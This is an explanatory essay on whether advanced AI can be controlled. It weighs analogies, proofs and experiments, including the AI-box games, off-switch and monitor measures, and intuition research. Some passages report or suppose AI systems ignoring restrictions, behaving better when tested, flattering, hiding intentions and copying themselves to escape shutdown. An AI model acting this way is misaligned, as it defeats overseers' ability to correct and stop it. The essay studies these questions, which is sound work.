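# Intuitive, formal and empirical arguments about whether advanced AI can be controlled

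## What it means to control an AI, and three ways to argue about it

The AI control problem is the question of how people can keep directing, correcting and stopping AI systems that are more capable than they are. The problem is most acute for superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers expect that no one could control such a system, while others expect its makers to manage it much as engineers manage other dangerous machines.

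The worry is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a people has destroyed its machines for fear that they would take over. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited the novel in a piece from about 1951 that reached print only after his death, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes; he thought that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. From about 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent AI theorist, turned the worry into a research problem under the name "Friendly AI", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a wide public with the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Nobody had settled whether the problem has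 a solution. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, noted that controllability "has not been formally established". He could find no academic publication devoted to the question, only blog posts and forum comments with opinions on both sides. (The lines from Turing and Good open the longer version of his paper, *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).)

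### Control, containment and alignment

Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, correct and stop an AI system, including when it would otherwise act differently. The last part matters most, because a system that follows an order it would have carried out anyway gives little evidence that people control it. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, give a stricter definition: people must be able to interrupt, override, redirect and constrain the system reliably while it is running, and it must still do useful work when nobody is intervening, which excludes a machine that does nothing.

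Containment, which is one part of control, means limiting what an AI system can reach and affect, for instance by cutting its internet connection or denying it permission to run code. Alignment means that the system's own aims match what its makers or users intend. The two terms roughly follow Bostrom's distinction between limiting what a system can do and shaping its aims. According to Yampolskiy, researchers generally agree that the limiting methods are at best temporary, but this is an opinion and no result supports it.

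Writers disagree about what counts as losing control of an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with over 100 expert contributors, uses "loss of control" only for cases where a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses a broader definition, under which people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) uses a still broader one, under which a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails is technically a case. Two people can therefore agree about the facts of every incident and still disagree about whether control has ever been lost.

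In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that most writing on the subject never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goal can't be something certain to happen anyway, such as the sunrise. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts. That seems a fair point about society, but the question about superintelligence is whether people can stop a particular system. Their observations that control comes in degrees and always belongs to somebody still apply to that question. A chatbot that refuses a customer's request because its developer trained it to refuse is under the developer's control and, in that respect, outside the customer's.

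### One order, four kinds of control

Yampolskiy illustrates four kinds of control with a passenger in a self-driving car who calls out "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it follows the command with some common sense and pulls over at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, the AI uses a model of the passenger to infer that they are probably looking for a restroom, and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the AI stops at the gym without waiting for a command, because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

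The name "aligned control" is unfortunate because it describes a way of taking orders, while alignment is a property of a system's aims. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) therefore call it "intention-based control" in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*.

Yampolskiy builds a dilemma from these four cases. Literal obedience is dangerous, as the highway example shows, and it can't be complete, because no system can follow the order "Disobey me" without also disobeying it. Delegation is safe only if the AI's judgement is good, and it puts the AI in charge either way. The two kinds of control in between gain safety by giving the system room to interpret orders, but the more room it has, the harder it is to predict. He concludes that people can have control or safety but not both.

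The tension is real, but the conclusion needs a further premise. A car that rolls on to the shoulder has used its own judgement, and the passenger has still got what they asked for. Controllability depends on how the car responds to the next order. If the passenger says "no, here, now" and the car stops, a person is still in control. Yampolskiy wants more than this because he holds that there is no such thing as partial safety when human extinction is possible. Someone who would settle for a low and falling risk can accept his four kinds of control and reject the dilemma.

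The gym example also helps with a dispute about whether an aligned system is automatically controllable. Uuk and colleagues hold that alignment with the developer's aims is sufficient for control but not necessary, because a perfectly aligned system stays controllable and good enough safety measures might control an unaligned one. Li and colleagues hold that alignment does not guarantee control. The two positions mostly concern different kinds of system. Li and colleagues have in mind models that behave well on average but can still disobey a stop order in a bad case. Uuk and colleagues have in mind a system that robustly pursues what its makers intend, and their claim that alignment is sufficient holds only if the makers also intend to be able to change course. A car built to pursue its passenger's health, even against the passenger's instructions, would not meet that condition.

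### Four claims inside one

The statement "a smarter system would be hard to contain" combines at least four claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

Whether an AI could escape control if it tried depends on both its capabilities and its opportunities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the deployment environment as a separate factor from capability, because an AI with access to cloud servers has ways to escape that a customer service chatbot lacks.

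One claim is that an advanced AI would try to escape control. A person can reject this claim and still grant that the AI could escape from anything. The usual reason for expecting an attempt is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

We could not verify beforehand that an advanced AI system is safe. This claim is about what people can know, and it could be true even of a harmless system.

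One claim is that overseers, meaning the people or weaker AIs that check what a stronger system produces, could not check an advanced AI's work. This claim can be false even if the one about verification is true, because checking one answer may be easy when nobody can verify the whole system.

| Claim | What it concerns | Arguments that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| It could get out if it tried | Capability and opportunity | Analogies and thought experiments; handicap chess, in which the stronger side starts with pieces missing; real failures of containment |
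| It would try | Propensity | Theorems about power-seeking; experiments on how coherently AI systems pursue goals; real incidents |
| We could not verify beforehand that it is safe | Knowledge before use | Computability proofs that no checker can clear every safe program |
| Weaker overseers could not check its work | Supervision during use | Proofs that a weaker party can keep control; tests of scalable oversight, meaning methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system reliably |

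An escape requires both of the first two claims to be true. Someone who gives the first an 80% probability, and the second a 25% probability if the first is true, gets a 20% probability that both are true. Two people can disagree widely about that figure while agreeing completely about how capable the system is. The other two claims bear on whether anyone would notice in time.

### Putting a number on "smarter"

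All four claims lean on words like "smarter" and "weaker", and no agreed scale of intelligence stands behind them. Where two sides compete and somebody keeps score, the Elo rating is a workable substitute. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised it for chess. It is a number for playing strength, set so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players:

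expected score of the weaker side = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as zero. The formula gives 1/2 when there is no gap. When the gap is 400 points, the exponent is 1, so the weaker side's expected score is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%. Over a hundred games that is about nine points, which could come from nine wins or eighteen draws. The expected score is 24% at a gap of 200 points and about 1% at 800. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker side by ten, but its expected score never reaches zero.

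The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate the gap from the weaker side's observed score s, as 400 × log10((1 − s)/s). This makes "smarter" measurable, because people can infer a difference in strength from results and then ask how large a head start would cancel it. That question fits containment rather well, since the people containing an AI have a head start. They build the system, choose what it can reach and hold the off switch.

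However, a rating applies only to the game that produced it. A chess program that plays far better than any human has no ability to escape from anything. An expected score is also an average over many games, so it is a poor guide to a contest in which people might not recover from a single loss.

### Three kinds of argument

An intuitive argument rests on analogy, thought experiment or common sense, without proof or measurement. Yampolskiy quotes one against the possibility of control, which is that humans control tigers by being smarter, so if humans are no longer the most intelligent, they may no longer be in control. His collection also includes one in favour from the AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who argue that people design the machine and therefore get to decide its goals.

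A formal argument proves its conclusion from stated definitions and assumptions. One such argument against control is the proof that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether that program is safe. Yampolskiy himself gives an example in favour of control, a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe, which people can verify completely from its source code. The two are compatible because people can verify a particular program even if no program can correctly judge them all.

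An empirical argument starts from experiments, measurements or recorded incidents. Li and colleagues supply evidence against control. They gave 900 high-risk tasks with explicit restrictions to an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and it continued on a forbidden course in 63% of them. Two sets of add-on safeguards reduced this only to 58% and 59%. In many failures the agent acknowledged the restriction but kept working towards the prohibited end. A review by Uuk and colleagues offers some evidence in favour of control. It covered 19 experimental studies of dangerous properties, and the study with the soundest method found evidence against situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances. A system would probably need that ability to outwit its overseers.

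People switch between these kinds of argument without noticing, and the word "impossible" makes the switch easy to miss. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes on this, said the word can mean either a mathematical proof from specified axioms or "I can't see any way to do that." He admitted that he had always used it in the second sense, so his claims were intuitive arguments that sounded formal. He also warned against declaring the problem unsolvable too early. The claim that no AI can be both powerful and friendly covers every possible design, so a single working design would refute it.

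### The linking assumption

A proof establishes with certainty what follows from its definitions, and an experiment gives evidence about what happened in its setting. Applying either result to real advanced AI also requires the linking assumption that the theorem's model or the experiment's setting resembles such AI closely enough for the result to carry over.

The "Disobey me" argument proves that no system can obey every conceivable order. But nobody's safety depends on a machine obeying that particular order, so the proof doesn't help answer the practical question of whether AI can be controlled. Other theorems are much more closely linked to that question, and disputes about them are usually about the link rather than the mathematics. For example, Uuk and colleagues mention a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and others about agents that learn from numerical rewards. It shows that for most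 ways of assigning the rewards, the best strategy is to seek power by keeping many options open. Whether this applies to a given AI depends on how closely that AI resembles an agent following the best strategy for such a reward.

Uuk and colleagues distinguish three kinds of validity for experiments. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it claims to measure, content validity is whether it covers the whole of that property, and external validity is whether the findings hold outside the test. All three limit what can be concluded from the 63% figure, though they don't make it wrong. Li and colleagues' test makers generated candidate tasks with jailbreak techniques, which are ways of prompting a model to break its rules, so a failure may show that the agent is easy to fool rather than that it resists being stopped. The tasks also cover only six kinds of risk, mostly to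 do with computer security, and the main results come from one model in one agent framework.

None of the 19 studies reached high external validity. Uuk and colleagues therefore rate loss of control as only "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of the outcome. Experiments with low external validity can overstate or understate the risk. An artificial prompt can draw out behaviour that would never appear in ordinary use, while a model that identifies a situation as a test, rightly or wrongly (test awareness), may behave better than it otherwise would. The results are also becoming outdated. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and its evidence against situational awareness already fits poorly with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to which models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. Better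 experiments can be more realistic, but perhaps never fully so, because a fully realistic test of whether a model can copy itself across the open internet and keep running there would require letting it try.

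## How arguments from analogy and thought experiment work

In an argument from analogy, someone points out that advanced AI resembles a well-understood case in some respects and concludes that AI will resemble it in another. A thought experiment uses an invented case in the same way. Both depend on whether the resemblance extends to whatever produced the outcome in the comparison case. Seven such arguments recur in the dispute over whether AI can be controlled, four against and three in favour.

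### The chess engine

Anyone can predict that a top chess engine will beat a novice, even though nobody can predict its next move. A person who could predict every move could play those moves and would be as strong as the engine. Similarly, if nobody can explain exactly how a superintelligence would get out of a sealed computer, that is only weak evidence that it couldn't.

This seems right as a point about evidence. It removes one reason for confidence, that nobody can think of an escape route, but it doesn't give a reason to expect an escape. People trust the engine to win because of a huge record of games, and no such record exists for superintelligence.

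Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, tries to close that gap using AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go within a day. He treats every attempt at control as a move in a much larger game, which is fair as long as neither side breaks the laws of physics. He argues that because a person can't beat AlphaZero in a fair game, a person can't win the larger one. He allows that someone might beat AlphaZero by cheating, such as by taking days over each move while the program gets minutes, or by consulting a stronger computer. But neither trick breaks a law of physics, so by his own definition both are fair in the game of control. People could likewise pause an AI while they think, or use other AIs to check it.

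The chess analogy also implicitly assumes that both sides start with equal forces and that the AI is trying to win. People containing an AI have a head start, and its value depends on how much greater intelligence helps in the task at hand. A genius can do no better at tic-tac-toe than a careful child. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggests that an AI probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because the weather is chaotic. She guesses that most domains leave plenty of room to outperform people, but calls it an open question.

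### Humans and gorillas

Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. If people build something more intelligent than themselves, they may end up in the gorillas' position. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem". In Boudry and Friederich's retelling in *The Selfish Machine*, the human and gorilla lineages split only about 10 million years ago, and the more intelligent one came to control the other's fate. The AI wouldn't have to be hostile to endanger people, just as farmers who clear forests can endanger gorillas without wishing them harm.

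The weak point is the premise that humans dominate other species because of individual intelligence. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's power comes from knowledge that other people accumulated and from institutions that let strangers cooperate. On this view, an AI would not outdo a society just by being somewhat smarter than any person. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

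This correction may only postpone the problem. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and coordinating with each other. A more lasting difference is that people build AI systems, choose what they learn and decide what they can access, whereas gorillas had no such control over humans.

### What evolution "trained" humans for

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue by analogy with human evolution. Natural selection kept whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, so in a loose sense it trained them to reproduce, yet humans went on to invent contraception.

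*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, uses squirrels to explain how evolution produces proxies, meaning stand-ins that track the real target under the conditions of training. Squirrels with an urge to hide nuts survived more winters. They did not need to understand winter or genes, and selection could produce a simple urge far more easily than a brain that plans for its offspring. Human taste has a similar history. Sweetness used to go with nutrition, so a liking for sugar served as a proxy. Once people could manufacture sweets, that liking no longer reliably led them to nutritious food.

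Developers train today's AI by gradient descent, in which a program computes how a small change to each of the model's adjustable internal numbers, or parameters, would affect its score, then adjusts them all slightly to improve it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this also keeps whatever improves the score, whether or not the developers intended it. Their example is flattery. Training rewards answers that people approve of, and in most training examples the approved answer is also the helpful one, so the data don't show whether a model should pursue approval or helpfulness. They expect a superintelligence trained this way to pursue proxies for what its developers wanted, which looked fine while it was weak.

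Some critics deny that humans failed evolution. *Evolution Solved Alignment*, an online essay, counts copies of human genes and calls the result an enormous success. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *A lot of people want kids* that hardly anyone tries to maximise their offspring. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, and births per woman in the most industrialised regions fell from roughly three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023. They also imagine a treatment that replaces a child's DNA with other molecules and makes the child immune to all illness, and they expect that most parents would eventually accept it.

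The treatment is a poor example because, as *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out, selection favours heritable traits, whatever molecule carries them, so healthy children who inherit their parents' traits would still count as a success. The point about effort is stronger. In the discussion below that post, one reader observes that people have far more babies than chance would produce and far fewer than they could. That is a fair description, and it makes the human case a partial success, which is less alarming than the line about contraception suggests.

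### The dispute over gradient descent

Another objection accepts the facts about humans but denies that they carry over to AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns during its life. Selection therefore influences motives indirectly, by building a brain that then does its own learning, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. They liken this to the difference between training a network directly and training a procedure that trains a network, and odd results would be unsurprising in the second case.

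They think human learning is the better parallel because, like AI training, it directly changes the connections that determine behaviour. A child raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very reliably come to think so too. The AI researcher Quintin Pope makes a related point about the human love of ice cream in his critique *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Evolution could not penalise that taste, because our ancestors had no ice cream, whereas developers can penalise an AI for misbehaviour that they see.

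The three authors founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. This is a reason to check their argument, but not to reject it.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already acknowledged this difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, which they finished in August 2025, three months before the essay appeared. The paper puts the human genome at about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent computes an adjustment for each of billions or trillions of parameters. They argue that this makes friendly motives less likely in AIs. Natural selection had so little room that genes for real friendship were a compact way to make someone look like a good friend, whereas gradient descent has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns and depends less on that shortcut. A model can learn to predict what a friendly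 person would write without becoming friendly, much as someone can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

This answers the claim that finer control over training must produce safer motives. But if coarse and fine processes both produce the wrong motives, the example of contraception doesn't support the conclusion, which has to rest on the more general claim that many different motives fit the same training data.

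Another reply is that developers can have access to every parameter without controlling the outcome. When *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter noted that developers change the parameters only through a loss function, the formula that scores the model's output, and a standard update rule, both simple enough to fit into DNA. That is true, but it leaves out the training data, which developers can choose and which contain a great deal of detail about what people value. S.K., who annotated the essay line by line, separately objects that the lending example fails for extramarital sex, which people kept having in societies that condemned it.

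Timing is a problem for Pope's point about ice cream, because developers can penalise only what they see, and some options, such as overpowering the developers, are open only to a system that is already strong. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that methods tested on weak systems must work on the first try with a strong one. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. They give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice problems and fix them.

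The evolution analogy still shows only that a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. The argument depends mainly on how often gradient descent does this and how bad the mismatch is, which analogies to squirrels and moral upbringing can't establish.

### Uncontrollable by definition

The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control". Rudnick tries to turn this into a demonstration that needs no facts about the world:

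1. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than every human.
2. Anyone who controls it limits what it can do.
3. Whoever limits what a superintelligence can do is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. So a human who controlled one would be at least as intelligent as it, which contradicts the definition.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the argument depends almost entirely on the third. Rudnick knows of a counterexample to that premise's general form. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* invades an ant's muscles and makes the ant bite down on a leaf high in a tree, where the fungus grows out of the body and infects more ants. He responds by restricting the premise to superintelligences, which excludes the ant. No superintelligences are known to exist, so he then needs some reason to believe the premise is true of them. Although the proof was supposed to rest on definitions,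 he suggests that limits may stop working above some threshold of intelligence and falls back on the chess analogy with AlphaZero.

Rudnick also claims too much. He means that control is impossible in every conceivable world, so one coherent counterexample refutes him. Suppose a person switches on a superintelligence and cuts the power a second later. The machine meets the definition of superintelligence by being better than any human at intellectual tasks, yet a less intelligent being has limited what it can do.

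Rudnick considers a more interesting exception, in which people shape the AI's aims before it becomes superintelligent. In a thought experiment, Gandhi is offered a button that would make him willing to kill, and he refuses to press it because he doesn't want to kill. An AI with peaceful aims might likewise protect them as it grew smarter. Rudnick answers that this would be only "insignificant" control. That may be so, but it weakens the conclusion from "no one could limit it" to "no one could limit it in the way that matters", and definitions alone can't establish the second claim.

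### The AI-box role-plays

Rudnick also relies on a game that Yudkowsky began playing in 2002. Communicating only by text, one person plays an AI confined to a computer and the other plays a gatekeeper who can let it out. Yudkowsky played the AI, and the gatekeeper would receive $10 for keeping it inside. The first two gatekeepers both let him out. By his later account, he then played three more games for stakes in the thousands of dollars, won one, lost two and stopped. He has not published the transcripts or explained how he won.

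The wins refute the claim that no sensible person would ever open the box. If a human can sometimes get out, a superintelligence presumably could too. But the wins give almost no idea how often this would happen. Three wins in five games would be compatible with any underlying success rate from about 15% to 95% even if the games were a random sample, and they were not, because the players were people curious enough to take part. The gatekeepers also knew that there was no AI in the box and that giving in would cost a modest sum of money.

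The secrecy weakens the evidence more than the sample size does. Without the transcripts, nobody can tell whether the gatekeepers gave in for reasons that would apply to a guard with a real AI. Both players were also human, so the games test whether a lone guard is reliable, with no known gap in intelligence between the players. A laboratory could require several people to approve a release, or build a system that nobody on duty can release.

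### The off switch

The most popular argument on the other side is that people can turn the machine off. President Trump confidently said that we "always have something to stop them". The core of this argument is sound, because an AI needs chips and electricity, people own both, and an AI can't generate power just by thinking.

The picture of a plug in a wall assumes that someone will notice the danger, be willing to act, act in time, and reach every computer on which the system is running. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, Yudkowsky and Soares challenge each of these assumptions. They argue that companies are reluctant to switch off systems that earn them revenue, and have explained away earlier warning signs. They also argue that a smart AI would hide its intentions until copies of it were running elsewhere, perhaps on stolen computers or in the data centre of a state willing to shelter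 it.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how companies were handling these steps in September 2026. Large AI systems run across many machines, so unplugging one would not shut them down. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company wants shutdown to become fully automatic in severe cases. Anthropic tested its monitor on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitor caught eight of the attacks in all ten trials and missed 20 in all ten. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips be designed not to run without a valid licence, which would build a switch into the hardware.

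So noticing was less reliable than switching off. People can improve both, and the reply from Yudkowsky and Soares also assumes an AI that tries to escape, hides the attempt and can keep itself running elsewhere. If AIs become willing to escape before they become good at hiding it, their early attempts will give people a warning, though it helps only if somebody acts on it.

### Choosing the machine's drives

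One argument holds that people design AI and so decide what it wants. According to Boudry and Friederich, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that humans seek dominance because natural selection made them that way. On this view, an AI has no such history, and people who expect it to crave power are projecting their own nature onto it. If this is right, it also undermines the gorilla problem, because humans and gorillas both evolved by natural selection.

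The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks objected in 2023 that AI has such a history, or soon will. AI systems vary, some do better in the market than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. Those are the standard minimal conditions for natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich accept that these conditions may hold, but they compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders have often selected for docility. The more foresight guides the selection, they argue, the less reason there is to expect the traits of wild animals. The exception is AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision, which they consider a grave danger.

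Domestication is a better analogy than wild evolution for an industry in which companies pick the models they like. But breeders, who also select by behavior, never had to worry that an animal was behaving well in order to be chosen, whereas AI developers might. "Design" is also too strong a word for what developers do. They write the training procedure, which then produces the model's drives. As far as anyone knows, for example, no company set out to give its chatbot an urge to flatter.

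Instrumental convergence is a separate difficulty, because it doesn't depend on an evolved craving for power. Boudry and Friederich explicitly set it aside.

### Intelligence without power

The last of the seven arguments is that intelligence doesn't outweigh resources. Grace lists other things that help people get their way, including money, allies, social standing and a reputation for being trustworthy. An AI may have none of these. It can't vote or own property, and its owners collect the proceeds of its work. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. By Grace's rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

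She also applies the argument for an AI catastrophe to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things that no individual can, yet few people conclude that they will kill everyone. Anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain why. One possible reason is that corporations are made of people, who can restrain them.

The evidence about income and Mensa comes from within one species, whose members may be too similar for intelligence to show its full effect. Grace anticipates this objection but doubts it, because roughly 2,000 Elo points separate the best human chess players from the worst, and computers took from the 1950s until 1997 to get from amateur to world-champion level. The chess comparison shows a wide human range in one skill, but it is little evidence of how a gap beyond the human range would affect the distribution of power.

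A bigger weakness is that the argument describes who is stronger at the start, and resources can change hands. Early humans were cleverer than other animals for a very long time before they dominated them, as a commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* points out. AI may not have to win its resources, because people can give it access to money, computers and decisions. Grace knows of no reason why the smarter side should always gain on the richer one, which seems a fair statement of the evidence. But the argument still depends on people keeping the resources they have.

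### A test for analogies

When evaluating any of these arguments, it helps to ask which feature of the familiar case produced the outcome and whether the AI case shares that feature.

One way to test an analogy is to look for cases that have the feature said to explain the outcome but turn out differently. A parasitic fungus that controls ants is a counterexample to the claim that the more intelligent side ends up in control. The ant is more intelligent than the fungus, so greater intelligence can't be enough by itself. The fungus has a direct route into the ant's muscles, which natural selection refined over countless infections, and a failed infection did the fungal species almost no harm. People also have direct access to an AI, since they can alter its parameters and cut its power, but they can fail safely only with systems too weak to do lasting harm. The fungus is therefore an encouraging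 precedent for controlling AIs that people can safely practise on, but a poor precedent for controlling any AI whose first escape would be irreversible.

The answer to the second question can change over time. A model that runs in a single data centre shares the relevant feature of a household appliance, because its owner can cut its power, but it loses that feature once there are copies on other people's computers.

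An analogy also loses its value as direct evidence comes in. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* illustrates this with war casualties. Most wars kill or injure fewer than a million people, which is a sensible starting point for guessing the casualties of the next war. It would be absurd to estimate casualties in the war in Ukraine that way, because there are reports from the war itself. The post argues that AI has reached the same stage, and that experiments on trained models should replace stories about evolution. That is right for present-day models, but there are no direct observations of superintelligence yet, so using experiments on current models to predict its behavior is still arguing from analogy, though the analogy is much closer than one with animals.

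## When an intuition counts as evidence

A person can find fault with every analogy about AI control and still feel sure that a superintelligence would escape, or that its makers would cope. The feeling may come from long experience that the person can't put into words, or it may be worth very little as evidence. Psychologists have a fairly good account of how to tell the difference, and the strength of the feeling has little to do with it.

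### What makes a hunch reliable

Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions after thinking of only one option. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could tell how each would do. He kept feeling this even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. When Kahneman and Klein wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they expected to disagree about how far to trust experts but found that they mostly agreed.

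They treat intuition as recognition, an idea they take from the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could pick out babies with life-threatening infections before the blood tests turned positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through specific cases with them and found the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

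On this account, a hunch is trustworthy under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that cues help predict what happens next, though not necessarily with certainty, and the person needs long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Poker qualifies because good bets pay off over time, even though any one of them may lose. Picking shares doesn't, because the price would already reflect any public clue to a share's future. Long-range political forecasting doesn't either. The experts in a long study by Philip Tetlock did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

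People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One early twentieth-century doctor often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's word "wicked" for environments like this, where experience makes people more confident but no more accurate.

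Confidence is generally a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because it depends largely on how coherent the information is, and weak information can be very coherent. None of this is controversial among people who study expertise. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expert judgment is real but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

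### Which judgments about AI qualify

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so nobody has had feedback on a judgment about one. Even famous AI researchers and people who have thought about the subject for twenty years fail the practice condition. It is harder to say whether the environment is regular. There may be stable patterns in how systems treat overseers far less capable than themselves, but nobody knows which present-day signs are associated with those patterns. Intuitions about superintelligence could still be correct, but they deserve much less trust than a nurse's, whether they are reassuring or alarming.

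Experts can easily miss where their skill ends. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise". An auditor, for example, may be excellent with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Yampolskiy directs a computer security laboratory. Computer security comes reasonably close to meeting both conditions, since attackers keep finding holes and defenders usually learn about them, although defenders get no feedback from a break-in they never detect. An experienced security engineer's intuition that a sealed-off computing environment will leak therefore counts as real evidence.

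*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks an argument that Yampolskiy made on a podcast into premises. One is that permanently safe AI would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more. Another is that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity, but not from an existential catastrophe. His professional experience supports the expectation of bugs. It is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would use a bug to escape permanently, because, as he says himself, people in his field get second chances.

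People who train and test AI models also get plenty of feedback, because they can guess how a model will respond to a prompt and check within minutes. Their hunches about the next version of a familiar model are probably worth something. But the patterns they rely on may change from one generation to the next, and the feedback could be misleading. If models behave better when they recognise a test, a researcher who sees them only in tests will keep getting confirmation that they behave well.

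Even sound judgments about today's models aren't enough to forecast what superintelligence will do. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes this point about people who turn laboratory findings into estimates such as a 15% chance of extinction. During the COVID pandemic, hospital data fed into epidemiological models that people could check against actual deaths. No comparable model connects laboratory failures to human extinction.

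### Strong intuitions and weak arguments

In a debate with Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel noticed that Muehlhauser and his colleagues seemed to have a strong intuition that advanced AI would be disastrous by default, but that when they argued carefully, they claimed only that superhuman AI "might plausibly kill everyone". Goertzel admitted that he was in the same position. He felt strongly that OpenCog, his own AI project, could grow into a benevolent intelligence if people raised it properly, but he could only defend the claim that this seemed plausible.

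Wei Dai, in *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?* (2012), suggests that bystanders to such a disagreement estimate how reliable each side's intuitions are and mix the two positions accordingly. They could consider what kind of thinking produced an intuition, how many people share it, and how accurate those people's past intuitions were. He adds that participants facing an important decision could pretend to be bystanders and act on "reliability-adjusted" intuitions instead of their raw ones.

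This seems sensible, though harder than it sounds. Counting the people who share an intuition overstates the evidence if they picked it up from each other. An argument made to defend an intuition isn't independent support for it either. Track records help a little. In the discussion under the post, one participant recalled that Goertzel had run an AI company with more than 100 employees during the dot-com boom and had thought it was close to success when the bubble burst. That is a reason to discount his optimism about building AI quickly, but it is weaker evidence about whether such an AI would be benevolent.

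Another reader proposed tracing an intuition back to its causes. The intuition should count as evidence if its source would count as evidence once written down properly, and it should count against the conclusion if it comes from a habit of thought that people distrust elsewhere. Mathematicians do something similar. Many results in topology seem wrong to beginners, and topologists learn to test reasonable-sounding statements against a stock of strange examples until their sense of what is reasonable improves. A reader pointed out that there was not much AI in 2012 to check intuitions against. There is far more now, which helps with intuitions about AI in general but only indirectly with those about superintelligence.

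### Why not just extrapolate?

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt thinks it would be a mistake to respond to unreliable intuitions by ignoring them and relying on current systems and trends instead. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), he starts from the idea that changes in quantity can bring unexpected changes in kind. Making models larger has given them abilities that nobody designed, so someone who extends existing trends will tend to miss whatever is new.

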